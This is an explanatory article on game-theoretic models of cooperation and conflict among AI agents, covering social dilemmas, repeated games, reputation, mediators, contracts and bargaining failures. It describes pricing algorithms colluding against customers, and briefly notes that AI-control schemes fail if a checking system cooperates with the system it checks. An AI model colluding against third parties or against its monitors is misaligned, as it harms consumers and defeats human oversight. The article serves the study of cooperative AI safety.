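# Mathematical models of cooperation and conflict among artificial agents

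## Games, agents and the three kinds of model

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, largely around economics and military strategy. Computer scientists now apply it to artificial agents, which are programs that act on information about their surroundings without a person approving each step. Some of these programs already deal mainly with one another. For example, the pricing software at one petrol station reacts to the software at the station across the road. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposed a research field for such cases, describes cooperation problems as those in which agents look for ways to become jointly better off. Two neighbouring traditions, evolutionary game theory and active inference, study many of the same situations but start from different ideas of what an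 agent is.

### Payoffs, equilibria and improvements

A game consists of some agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent at every outcome. The payoff is a number representing how much the agent values the outcome. This doesn't imply that a program has feelings, since payoffs only summarise what its choices tend towards. Payoffs need not be money or reflect selfish goals. For example, a program that raises funds for a hospital has a high payoff where the hospital does well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that when the members of a group each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals are, they may all achieve less than if they had not done so.

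A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. In a game that agents play once, a pure strategy is one of the actions, and a mixed strategy picks among the actions at random with fixed probabilities. When payoffs depend on chance, agents compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash set out the idea in his 1950 doctoral dissertation. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, because the definition rules out only gains that an agent could make by acting alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, and an outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no such change is possible. Much of the theory of cooperation is about equilibria that are not on that frontier.

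### The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt

By convention, each agent can "cooperate" or "defect", and four letters stand for the payoffs. Each agent gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). In the table, the cooperator's payoff comes first when the actions differ.

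| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T=4, R=3, P=2, S=1) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | Both defect |
| Chicken (T=4, R=3, S=2, P=1) | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | Exactly one defects (either one) |
| Stag Hunt (R=4, T=3, P=2, S=1) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | Both cooperate; both defect |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. If one agent cooperates, the other earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If one agent defects, the other earns 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so both agents defect and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, but an agent that switches to cooperation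 alone gets only 1. Trust does not remove the temptation to defect, because an agent certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is better.

Games of this kind are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. They can have any number of players. Suppose four agents each hold 1 unit and may put it into a common pot. The pot is doubled, and the four share it equally. An agent who contributes a unit gets only half a unit back from it, so each does better to keep it, and everyone ends with 1 unit instead of the 2 they would have had if all had contributed. Economists run versions of this "public goods game" in the laboratory.

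Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped. Two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. Going straight is still the better reply to a driver who swerves (4 rather than 3), but swerving is now the better reply to one who goes straight (2 rather than 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, and each agent prefers the one in which the other swerves. Both equilibria are on the Pareto frontier, and with these payoffs the total is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do, so the agents are in conflict only over who gets the 4. If both go straight in pursuit of their preferred equilibrium, they crash and get 1 each.

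The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the other driver swerves. Swerving then earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average, and going straight earns 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p. These are equal at p = ½, so when both drivers choose at random with even odds, neither can gain by changing. Each gets 2.5 on average, and they crash a quarter of the time. If both agreed to swerve, each would get 3, but the agreement would not hold by itself because either driver could get 4 by going straight.

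The Stag Hunt swaps the two highest payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fable comes from Rousseau. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters after a stag lose track of each other, and each must decide whether to carry on or settle for a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. If the partner carries on, hunting stag earns 4 and hunting hare earns 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if the partner hunts hare, hunting stag earns 1 and hunting hare earns 2. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore a lack of trust. If p is now the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns 1 + 3p on average and hunting hare earns 2 + p, so stag is the better choice only if p is above ½. This threshold depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example gives 4 for a shared stag, 0 for a failed hunt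 and 3 for a hare in any case, which raises the threshold to ¾.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, sort the games by two motives for defecting. Greed is present when T exceeds R, and fear when P exceeds S. Chicken has only greed, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. They also use "social dilemma" more loosely, for any game with at least one of these motives in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). The Stag Hunt meets these conditions. Chicken, with the numbers in the table, narrowly fails the last one because both sides equal 6. The narrower definition seems more useful for choosing a remedy. Reassurance may be enough in a Stag Hunt, and a convention about who gives way may be enough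 in Chicken. In a true social dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever it believes the others will do, so the rules have to change, for instance by having the same agents meet again.

### What an agent is in each tradition

In classical game theory, an agent maximises expected payoff. The standard treatment assumes that every agent is rational and knows the game, that every agent knows this about the others, and so on without end. These are strong assumptions about people, and they may suit software better in some respects and worse in others. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) argue that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied, and that the differences bring opportunities as well as difficulties.

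In evolutionary game theory, an agent carries a strategy instead of calculating what to do, and the strategy spreads if it does well. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, describes the method as the study of long-run outcomes in a large population whose members reproduce according to their results in games against one another. In the Stag Hunt, the threshold of ½ then refers to a share of the population rather than one hunter's degree of belief. Where more than half hunt stag, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters and their share grows; where fewer than half do, it shrinks. For software, "reproduction" can mean that developers copy and customers keep whatever performed well.

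Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others developed it as an account of the brain. An agent here is a system that acts on a generative model, which is a probabilistic model linking hidden states of the world to what the agent observes. The agent perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit its observations, and free energy measures the misfit. The same model includes the agent's goals, as observations that the agent treats as likely or preferred. An active inference hunter holds a belief about what sort of partner it has, and may choose an action partly because the result will reveal the partner's type. A payoff maximiser can also give up some payoff for information, but only to gain higher payoffs later.

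### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Game theorists sort interactions by how far the agents' interests overlap. In fully cooperative settings the agents share one objective, in fully competitive settings each gains only what another loses, and all other settings are mixed-motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* notes that virtually all dealings between people are mixed-motive, including those within families and sports teams. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, build on this division to distinguish three ways a group of AI agents can fail.

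Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small and the models are old, but the failures did not come from a lack of skill, since each convention works among drivers who share it.

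Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, which includes wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake. Mutual defection is therefore conflict in all three games of the table, although two hunters who both end up with hare look more like a case of miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues allow can occur when interests overlap heavily without being identical. The distinction matters mainly because they expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflict, where the agents' own objectives lead them away from the good outcome and greater ability may make matters worse.

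Collusion is cooperation that should not happen. The usual example is firms keeping prices high at their customers' expense, often in secret. The colluding agents may reach the Pareto frontier of their own game, but they harm people who are not players in it.

### Aligned with one another, or with people

Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Alignment in this sense does not make agents cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that faithfully serve different principals will both defect, and each principal will get 2 instead of the 3 they would have got if both agents had cooperated. Hammond and colleagues make the stronger claim that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous results even when their objectives are very similar.

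One possible solution is to build agents that care about one another's success. The Cooperative AI Foundation grants that this is possible in principle, but expects buyers to want agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. A second difficulty would remain even if buyers didn't want those traits.

In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that sets prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Assad and colleagues (2020), whose study Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that margins over the wholesale price then rose by 9 per cent at stations that had competitors, and by 28 per cent where just two stations shared a market. Two such stations can be modelled as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Moving from 2 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement for the stations. Drivers, who have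 no payoff in that table, pay all of the higher margin, and some who would have bought at the old price now go without, so drivers lose more than the stations gain. Better alignment between the two pricing programs therefore reduces social welfare, the sum of payoffs to everyone affected.

The same thing could happen to safety measures. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another's work, and these proposals fail if the two systems cooperate.

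### What each kind of evidence can settle

Flood and Dresher ran the first experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues often cooperated. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. Nash replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game, and that nobody can be expected to reason backwards through all of it, so the result left open what is rational in a single round. He was defending a theorem about what follows if agents are rational in a defined sense, while the experiment showed how two clever people played.

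Simulations fall somewhere between the other two kinds of model. Leibo and colleagues contrast the prescriptive question of what each agent should do with the descriptive question of what happens in a group when every agent follows a particular learning rule. Their agents learned to play two video games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pair. When reduced to a table of four payoffs, both games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Yet the same factor encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, a difference that no analysis of the tables could have predicted. The simulations capture more detail than the tables, but their findings strictly hold only for those agents in those environments.

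In an experiment, researchers put existing systems or people into a situation they control and change one thing at a time. For example, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests language models on the three games in the table, as well as the public goods game and a bidding game called the Traveler's Dilemma. Researchers know the payoffs because they set them. But they cannot be sure that a model that cooperates in a textbook game, which may have appeared many times in its training text, would also cooperate when handling a customer's money.

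Deployed systems involve real money, but the observer doesn't have a table of the payoffs. Assad and colleagues measured petrol stations' margins before and after the stations adopted pricing software. The margins support a fairly strong inference that the programs had learned to avoid price wars, but the study didn't examine the programs themselves.

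## Theorems on repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent defects whatever it expects its partner to do. A cooperation mechanism changes the rules of the game, but not the agents' values, so that cooperation can be an equilibrium. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines four such mechanisms. With repetition, the same agents play many rounds and remember what each did. With reputation, agents change partners every round, and each new partner sees some information about their past behavior. With mediation, an agent may let a third party, whose complete plan is public, choose for it. With a contract, the agents agree on payments to one another that depend on how they act.

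To qualify, a mechanism has to change the consequences of defecting, and many sensible-looking arrangements don't. Tewolde and colleagues mention talk before the game, a first mover who publicly commits to an action, and an adviser who recommends an action to each agent. None of these alters the payoffs, so defecting remains the better choice.

### Repetition and the grim trigger

Suppose that after each round the same two agents play another with probability δ, the discount factor. The discount factor can also represent patience, since an agent that values a payoff in the next round at 80 per cent of the same payoff now makes the same choices as one that expects another round with probability 0.8. In both cases, a payoff n rounds ahead is weighted by δⁿ.

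Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until anybody defects, and defecting in every round after that. If both agents follow it, each gets R every time, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

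δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = ½. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the agent expects an average of at least one later round. When δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 12. Defecting later doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round.

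*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same threshold. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below ½, but many others appear as soon as δ reaches ½.

For repetition to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents must not know which round is the last. In a known last round, both defect because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Nothing they do in the round before can then change the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash thought nobody could be expected to carry this reasoning through a hundred rounds.

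Cooperation can survive a known last round if the agents are slightly unsure of each other. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proposed this explanation in the early 1980s. If there is a small chance that the partner rewards cooperation and punishes defection regardless of its own interest, a selfish agent gains by acting like such a partner, at least until the end is near. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that this kind of explanation can account for almost any outcome. A theorist can obtain every outcome that endless repetition allows by changing which unusual type of partner the agents suspect, even if they consider that type very unlikely.

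### Threats that agents would carry out

Tit for tat, which Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous, is a milder strategy than grim trigger. The agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Permanent defection earns the same against tit for tat as against grim trigger. Defecting every other round earns 4 and 1 in turn, which is no better than a steady 3 when δ is at least ½. Two agents that play tit for tat are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least ½, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

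If one of them defects anyway, tit for tat requires the other to retaliate. The two then take turns defecting, and the retaliating agent gets 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on. If it overlooks the defection instead, both return to cooperation and it gets 3 every round. Over each pair of rounds, retaliating yields 4 + δ and forgiving yields 3 + 3δ, so forgiving is better whenever δ is above ½. In that case, a selfish agent would not carry out the threat that was supposed to keep its partner cooperating.

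Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out equilibria that rest on such threats. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onwards, including points the agents would never reach by following the strategies. With the standard payoffs, tit for tat passes this test only when δ is exactly ½. Grim trigger passes at any δ from ½ upwards. After a defection, each agent expects the other to defect forever, so its best reply is to defect.

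### The folk theorem

Repetition can sustain other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it by the 1950s, before anyone had published it. An agent's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it replies as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 2, because an agent can always get at least that much by defecting. According to the theorem, any feasible set of average payoffs in which every agent gets more than its reservation value can be achieved in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, if δ is close enough to 1.

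The proof generalises grim trigger. The agents follow an agreed pattern until one departs from it, and then the others hold that agent to its reservation value. Subgame perfection makes this harder because punishing may also hurt the punishers, who then need a reason to go through with it. Threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish, and anyone who fails to punish that failure, may not be enough with discounting, because the threats may have to grow harsher than the game permits. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin have both agents punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any departure and then return to the agreed pattern. For three or more players, they add a condition on the payoffs that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

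The agreed pattern can be unfair. Suppose one agent cooperates in every round while the other defects in two rounds out of five, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual defection. The exploited agent averages 2.2 and the exploiter 3.4. A patient agent accepts 2.2 because mutual defection would give it only 2. Defection by both in every round is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Rasmusen (1992) reduces the folk theorem to the statement that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem is therefore a weak prediction, because patient and rational agents might do almost anything. It does establish that the payoffs in a repeated dilemma don't force them to defect.

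### Reputation with changing partners

A seller in an online market may never meet the same buyer twice, so any retaliation has to come from strangers who know something about the seller's past. Let δ now be the probability that an agent plays again with anybody. If all future partners defect against an agent that has cheated once, the sums are the same as for grim trigger, and a δ of ½ is again enough to sustain cooperation.

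An agent that punishes a cheat can look like a cheat itself. Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and Carl later defects against Ann to punish her. If Dora sees only that Carl defected, she can't tell him from a cheat, and if she punishes him, he would have done better if he had cooperated with Ann. Tewolde and colleagues address this problem with a rule known as standing. Everyone starts with a good label, and an agent loses it only by defecting against partners who all had good labels. Agents cooperate with partners whose label is good and defect against the rest. Carl keeps his label because Ann had already lost hers. To work out Carl's label, though, Dora needs to know about his partners, their partners, and so on back to the beginning.

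First-order information is a record of an agent's own actions, with nothing about its partners. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) examines how much cooperation such records can support in a large population. It proves that cooperation is impossible in strict equilibria, where an agent would do worse by departing from its strategy, if the payoffs are "submodular". Roughly, this means that an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

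The standard payoffs lie on the boundary, where the gains from defecting, T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector, are both 1. Let V be what an agent gains in the future by having cooperated rather than defected today. If the record shows only the agent's own action, V is the same whoever the partner is. The agent needs V to be more than 1 to cooperate with a good partner and less than 1 to punish a bad one, so it must treat all partners alike. But if everyone does that, a bad record has no consequences, V is zero, and everyone defects. When P − S is larger than T − R, V can lie between them, and the agent can then cooperate with good partners and punish bad ones.

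Richer records remove the problem, and they don't have to cover an agent's whole history. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that a large society can sustain any action that gives agents more than their reservation value if a record can depend on what both agents did in each match. Clark and colleagues also proved in 2019 that cooperation in strict equilibrium is again impossible if agents can erase their first-order records. For example, a seller has little to lose by cheating if it can delete its bad reviews, or perhaps start again under a new name.

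At the other extreme, *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation although each agent knows only its own experience. Proofs of this kind rely on contagion, in which an agent that has been cheated starts to defect against everyone, its victims do the same, and the defections eventually reach the original cheat. This threat can be strong enough to keep selfish agents honest, but carrying it out destroys cooperation for the whole community.

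### A mediator that acts for those who delegate

Repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation only if there is likely to be a next round, but a mediator can do so even in a game played once. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of all the agents if they all delegate to it, and will otherwise defect on behalf of those who did. The table gives one agent's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

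| Agent's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect directly | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the partner delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too. If it refuses, it gets 2 by defecting or 1 by cooperating. Delegating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does. An agent that delegates can't become the lone cooperator, because the mediator cooperates for one agent only when it cooperates for both.

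The harsh clause is necessary because if the mediator cooperated for whoever delegated, an agent could stay out, defect and collect 4. The clause is also needed in the public goods game in which four agents each hold a unit and the pot doubles. With it, an agent that stays out ends up with at most 1 unit instead of 2. Without it, the agent could keep its own unit and take its share of the other three contributions, for a total of 2.5. The drawback is that one stubborn or faulty agent deprives the whole group of the gains from cooperation.

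Tewolde and colleagues compare mediation to drivers letting a navigation system choose their route. The analogy is loose because a mediator may choose a worse action for its users when another player opts out, which a navigation system doesn't normally do.

### A contract that makes defectors pay

Suppose instead that the two agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If one defects, the defector gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the cooperator gets 1 + 2 = 3. If both defect, each gets 2. An agent now earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation is dominant. In equilibrium both agents cooperate and neither pays. Any payment above 1 would work, because the payment only has to exceed both T − R and P − S, which each equal 1 here.

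Signing is also rational if the contract takes effect only when both agents accept. An agent that refuses plays the ordinary game and gets 2, while each agent gets 3 if both accept. The requirement that both accept matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note in citing an earlier result, payments that each agent promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Contracts can also produce outcomes that no choice of actions in the original game would give. In an example from *CoopEval*, one agent can earn 1 for itself or give up that 1 so that its partner can earn 10. Without a contract, it takes the 1. If the partner promises 5 in return, both end up with 5, which is more than the first agent could have earned in the original game. This only works if payoffs can be transferred. A keepsake, for example, may be worth a great deal to its owner and little to anyone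 else. Some designs rule out every equilibrium with a wasteful outcome but can still divide the gains very unequally.

### One theorem for the four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues combine these results in a single theorem. In any game with finitely many agents and actions, if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, each of the four mechanisms can achieve that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, δ must be high enough. The theorem's version of reputation also lets agents see the history of their partners, their partners' partners, and so on. If agents can see only a partner's own matches, the proof establishes a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfection.

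As in grim trigger, the agents in all four proofs aim for the preferred outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anything goes wrong. In the versions of mediation and contracting that the theorem covers, agents first propose mediators or contracts and vote on them, so the proof works backwards from the last step. If the vote picks an unsuitable mediator, everyone ignores it and defects, and no agent gains by deviating alone. If it picks the right one, everyone delegates. Since the agents can foresee this, they propose and approve the right one.

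The theorem also applies outside social dilemmas. In Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 2.5 on average in the mixed equilibrium. They can sustain mutual swerving by agreeing to play the mixed equilibrium from then on if either ever goes straight. A driver who breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 2.5 on average in each later round, so the agreement holds if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5) = ⅔.

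However, "every player" includes only the players in the game, not others affected by the outcome, such as customers. Two petrol stations that compete daily in the same market satisfy the conditions of the theorem, and both prefer high prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could be used for collusion.

### Selection, enforcement and error

Under each of the four mechanisms, it remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and turn down any contract. Tewolde therefore notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the theorem doesn't establish whether a language model will recognise the cooperative equilibrium, choose it or carry it out correctly. In the *CoopEval* experiments, mechanisms with the same theoretical guarantee led to very different amounts of cooperation.

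Whether an agent should cooperate can depend on what it expects its partner to do. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each agent chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection. Two grim-trigger agents get 15 each, and two defectors get 10 each. If one agent plays each strategy, the defector gets 12 and the other agent gets 9. These payoffs have the order of a Stag Hunt, so an agent no longer gains by defecting against a grim-trigger partner, but it still has to trust that its partner will play grim trigger. Grim trigger is the better choice if the agent believes the probability of this is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is ¼ here. The required probability is ⅔ at δ = 0.6, and at the threshold of δ = ½ the agent would have to be certain. The grim-trigger condition therefore gives the minimum δ for cooperation, and agents who know little about each other may need a δ well above this minimum.

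In repeated play, the agents punish defectors themselves, and subgame perfection guarantees that they have an incentive to do so. The other mechanisms assume that somebody enforces the rules. An agent that defects under a contract receives 4 and would rather not pay the 2 it owes, so a court or platform must be able to collect. A mediator must do what it announced, and records must be accurate. The theorems assume all this, which may be reasonable for agents on a single well-run platform but is much less so for agents that interact across companies or countries.

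Errors do the most damage to the simplest strategies. If two grim-trigger agents each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance that they are still cooperating after a hundred rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat agents alternate defections and average a payoff of 2.5 each until another slip changes the pattern. Shorter punishments help. At δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection lower a defector's payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, more than the 1 it gained, and both agents can then cooperate again. One round would lower it by only 0.8, too little to deter defection.

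Agents may also be unable to see who did what. If two boats share a lake and each crew observes only the remaining stock of fish, a low stock could mean that either boat overfished, or that neither did. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that the folk theorem still holds under this kind of noise, mainly on the condition that there are ways of playing in which a departure by one agent never produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a departure by another. Otherwise the agents may be unable to punish whoever departed without also punishing the others.

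The theory offers less when agents change partners. A deal can fail even when both sides acted in good faith, but *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* finds that the standard models of reputation largely leave out such failures. The paper concludes that community enforcement has a comparative advantage where the stakes are low. That seems plausible, since deterring an agent from a large temptation requires a harsh punishment, which an honest agent whose deal happened to fail would also suffer.

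## Why agents that could agree still end in conflict

The theorems on repetition and the other mechanisms show that good outcomes can be equilibria, but agents still have to settle on one, and they can fail. For example, two sides that expect to fight over a prize could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers three reasons why rational states might not do so. A side may have private information that it has reason to misstate, the sides may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. His argument needs only payoffs and probabilities, so it can also be applied to software.

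### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A fight costs each side 20 and gives the winner everything, and A wins with probability 0.6. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. Each side prefers any share larger than its value from fighting, so every division that gives A more than 40 and less than 80 is a Pareto improvement on fighting.

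In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. A change in p moves the range but doesn't change its width, which is the sum of the costs. Lower costs therefore leave less room for a deal. With costs of 5 each, the range in the example shrinks to between 55 and 65.

Therefore, even if both sides expected to gain from a war, that doesn't fully explain why they fought, because both could have gained more from a deal. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize finely enough.

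### Private information and reasons to misstate it

Now suppose A may be stronger than it looks. The probability that A is strong is q. A strong A wins a fight with probability 0.9, and an ordinary A wins with probability 0.6, as before. A knows whether it is strong, but B knows only q. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. An ordinary A accepts 40, but a strong A expects 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from fighting and refuses anything less.

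| B's offer to A | B's payoff if A is ordinary | B's payoff if A is strong | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | −10 (A fights) | 60 − 70q |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The low offer is better for B if 60 − 70q > 30, that is, when q < 3/7. If q is ¼, B averages 42.5 with the low offer, and the two sides fight a quarter of the time. B reasonably accepts some risk of a fight to avoid conceding too much to an opponent who is probably ordinary.

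A could tell B how strong it is, but if a claim of strength raised the offer from 40 to 70, an A of ordinary strength would make it too. Fearon proves for a similar model that announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoff leave the risk of war unchanged, as long as the side making demands doesn't choose among them at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected some bluster from Russia and discounted the warning. Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

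Private information can also make both sides overconfident. In the example, no division satisfies both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. Fearon argues, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, that rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they must disagree because one side knows something the other doesn't. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing war plans makes them less useful.

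### Promises that the agents cannot keep

Suppose instead that everyone knows A's chance of winning, which is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 next year, and that both sides care only about who holds the prize in the end. A offers B 30. B expects only 20 from fighting now, so it would accept if the deal were going to last. But a fight next year would be worth −10 to B, so A could then demand everything and B would give in. B foresees this and fights now. A also does worse, getting 40 from the fight instead of the 70 it would have kept under the deal. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to commit, not from the shift in power itself. A payment in advance would also prevent the war, if A had something to offer that it couldn't later take back.

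Fearon is less persuaded that indivisible stakes explain conflict. Rivals for a throne can't each take half of it, but in principle the sides can pay compensation, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 20 more for each than fighting. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 20 from a fight. The lottery works only if the loser is bound by the result, and Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

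Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies this analysis to AI as part of a research agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. These systems may differ from states in how well they can make commitments, modify themselves and predict one another. In one example, which Clifton takes from Powell, the two sides replace the lottery with a war simulator they both trust, and the winner of the simulated war takes the territory.

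### Fair divisions that do not fit together

Even if both sides know everything relevant and can sign binding agreements, they must still pick a point between 40 and 80. In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule, now called the Nash bargaining solution, that picks the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If A's share is x, the product is (x − 40)(80 − x), which is largest at x = 60. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier, agents in identical positions must get the same payoff, changing the units of payoff must not affect the outcome, and neither must removing options that the rule would not have chosen.

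Other rules are also reasonable. If B thinks that fairness means half each, it claims 50 while A claims 60, and the claims add up to more than 100. Two rules from the bargaining literature can also conflict. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each agent's gain over fighting proportional to the most it could have gained. Suppose the law forbids any settlement that gives A more than 65. The Nash solution still gives A 60, because the law removes only options that it would not have selected. But the most A can gain is now 25, while B can still gain 40, so Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 55 and B about 45. If A is programmed to demand its Nash share and B its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, the claims add up to about 105. The two then fight and get 40 and 20, although each would have done better by accepting the other's proposal.

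Agents may fail to agree even if they use the same rule. If B believes that fighting costs A 30 instead of 20, it calculates A's Nash share as 55 and claims 45 for itself. A can't easily correct the error, because it would say its costs were low even if they were high. Clifton suggests that agents commit to a procedure, such as alternating offers, which leaves more room for such differences than a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

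### Threats and races to commit first

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other a choice between a payoff of 2 for swerving and 1 for crashing. The other driver swerves, and the committed driver gets 4. Both drivers therefore want to commit first, and they crash if they commit at the same moment. Clifton discusses such commitment races as a danger for AI systems or the people in charge of them, who may want to lock in demands early to improve their bargaining positions.

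Threats also give each side a reason to commit first and to let the other see that it has. In Clifton's example, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so the threat isn't subgame-perfect and the target can ignore it. If the threatener has already committed to carrying it out, the target does better to give in. But if the target has already committed to refusing, a threatener that commits to its threat loses 2. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, the threatener carries out the threat and both end up worse off than if there had been no threat.

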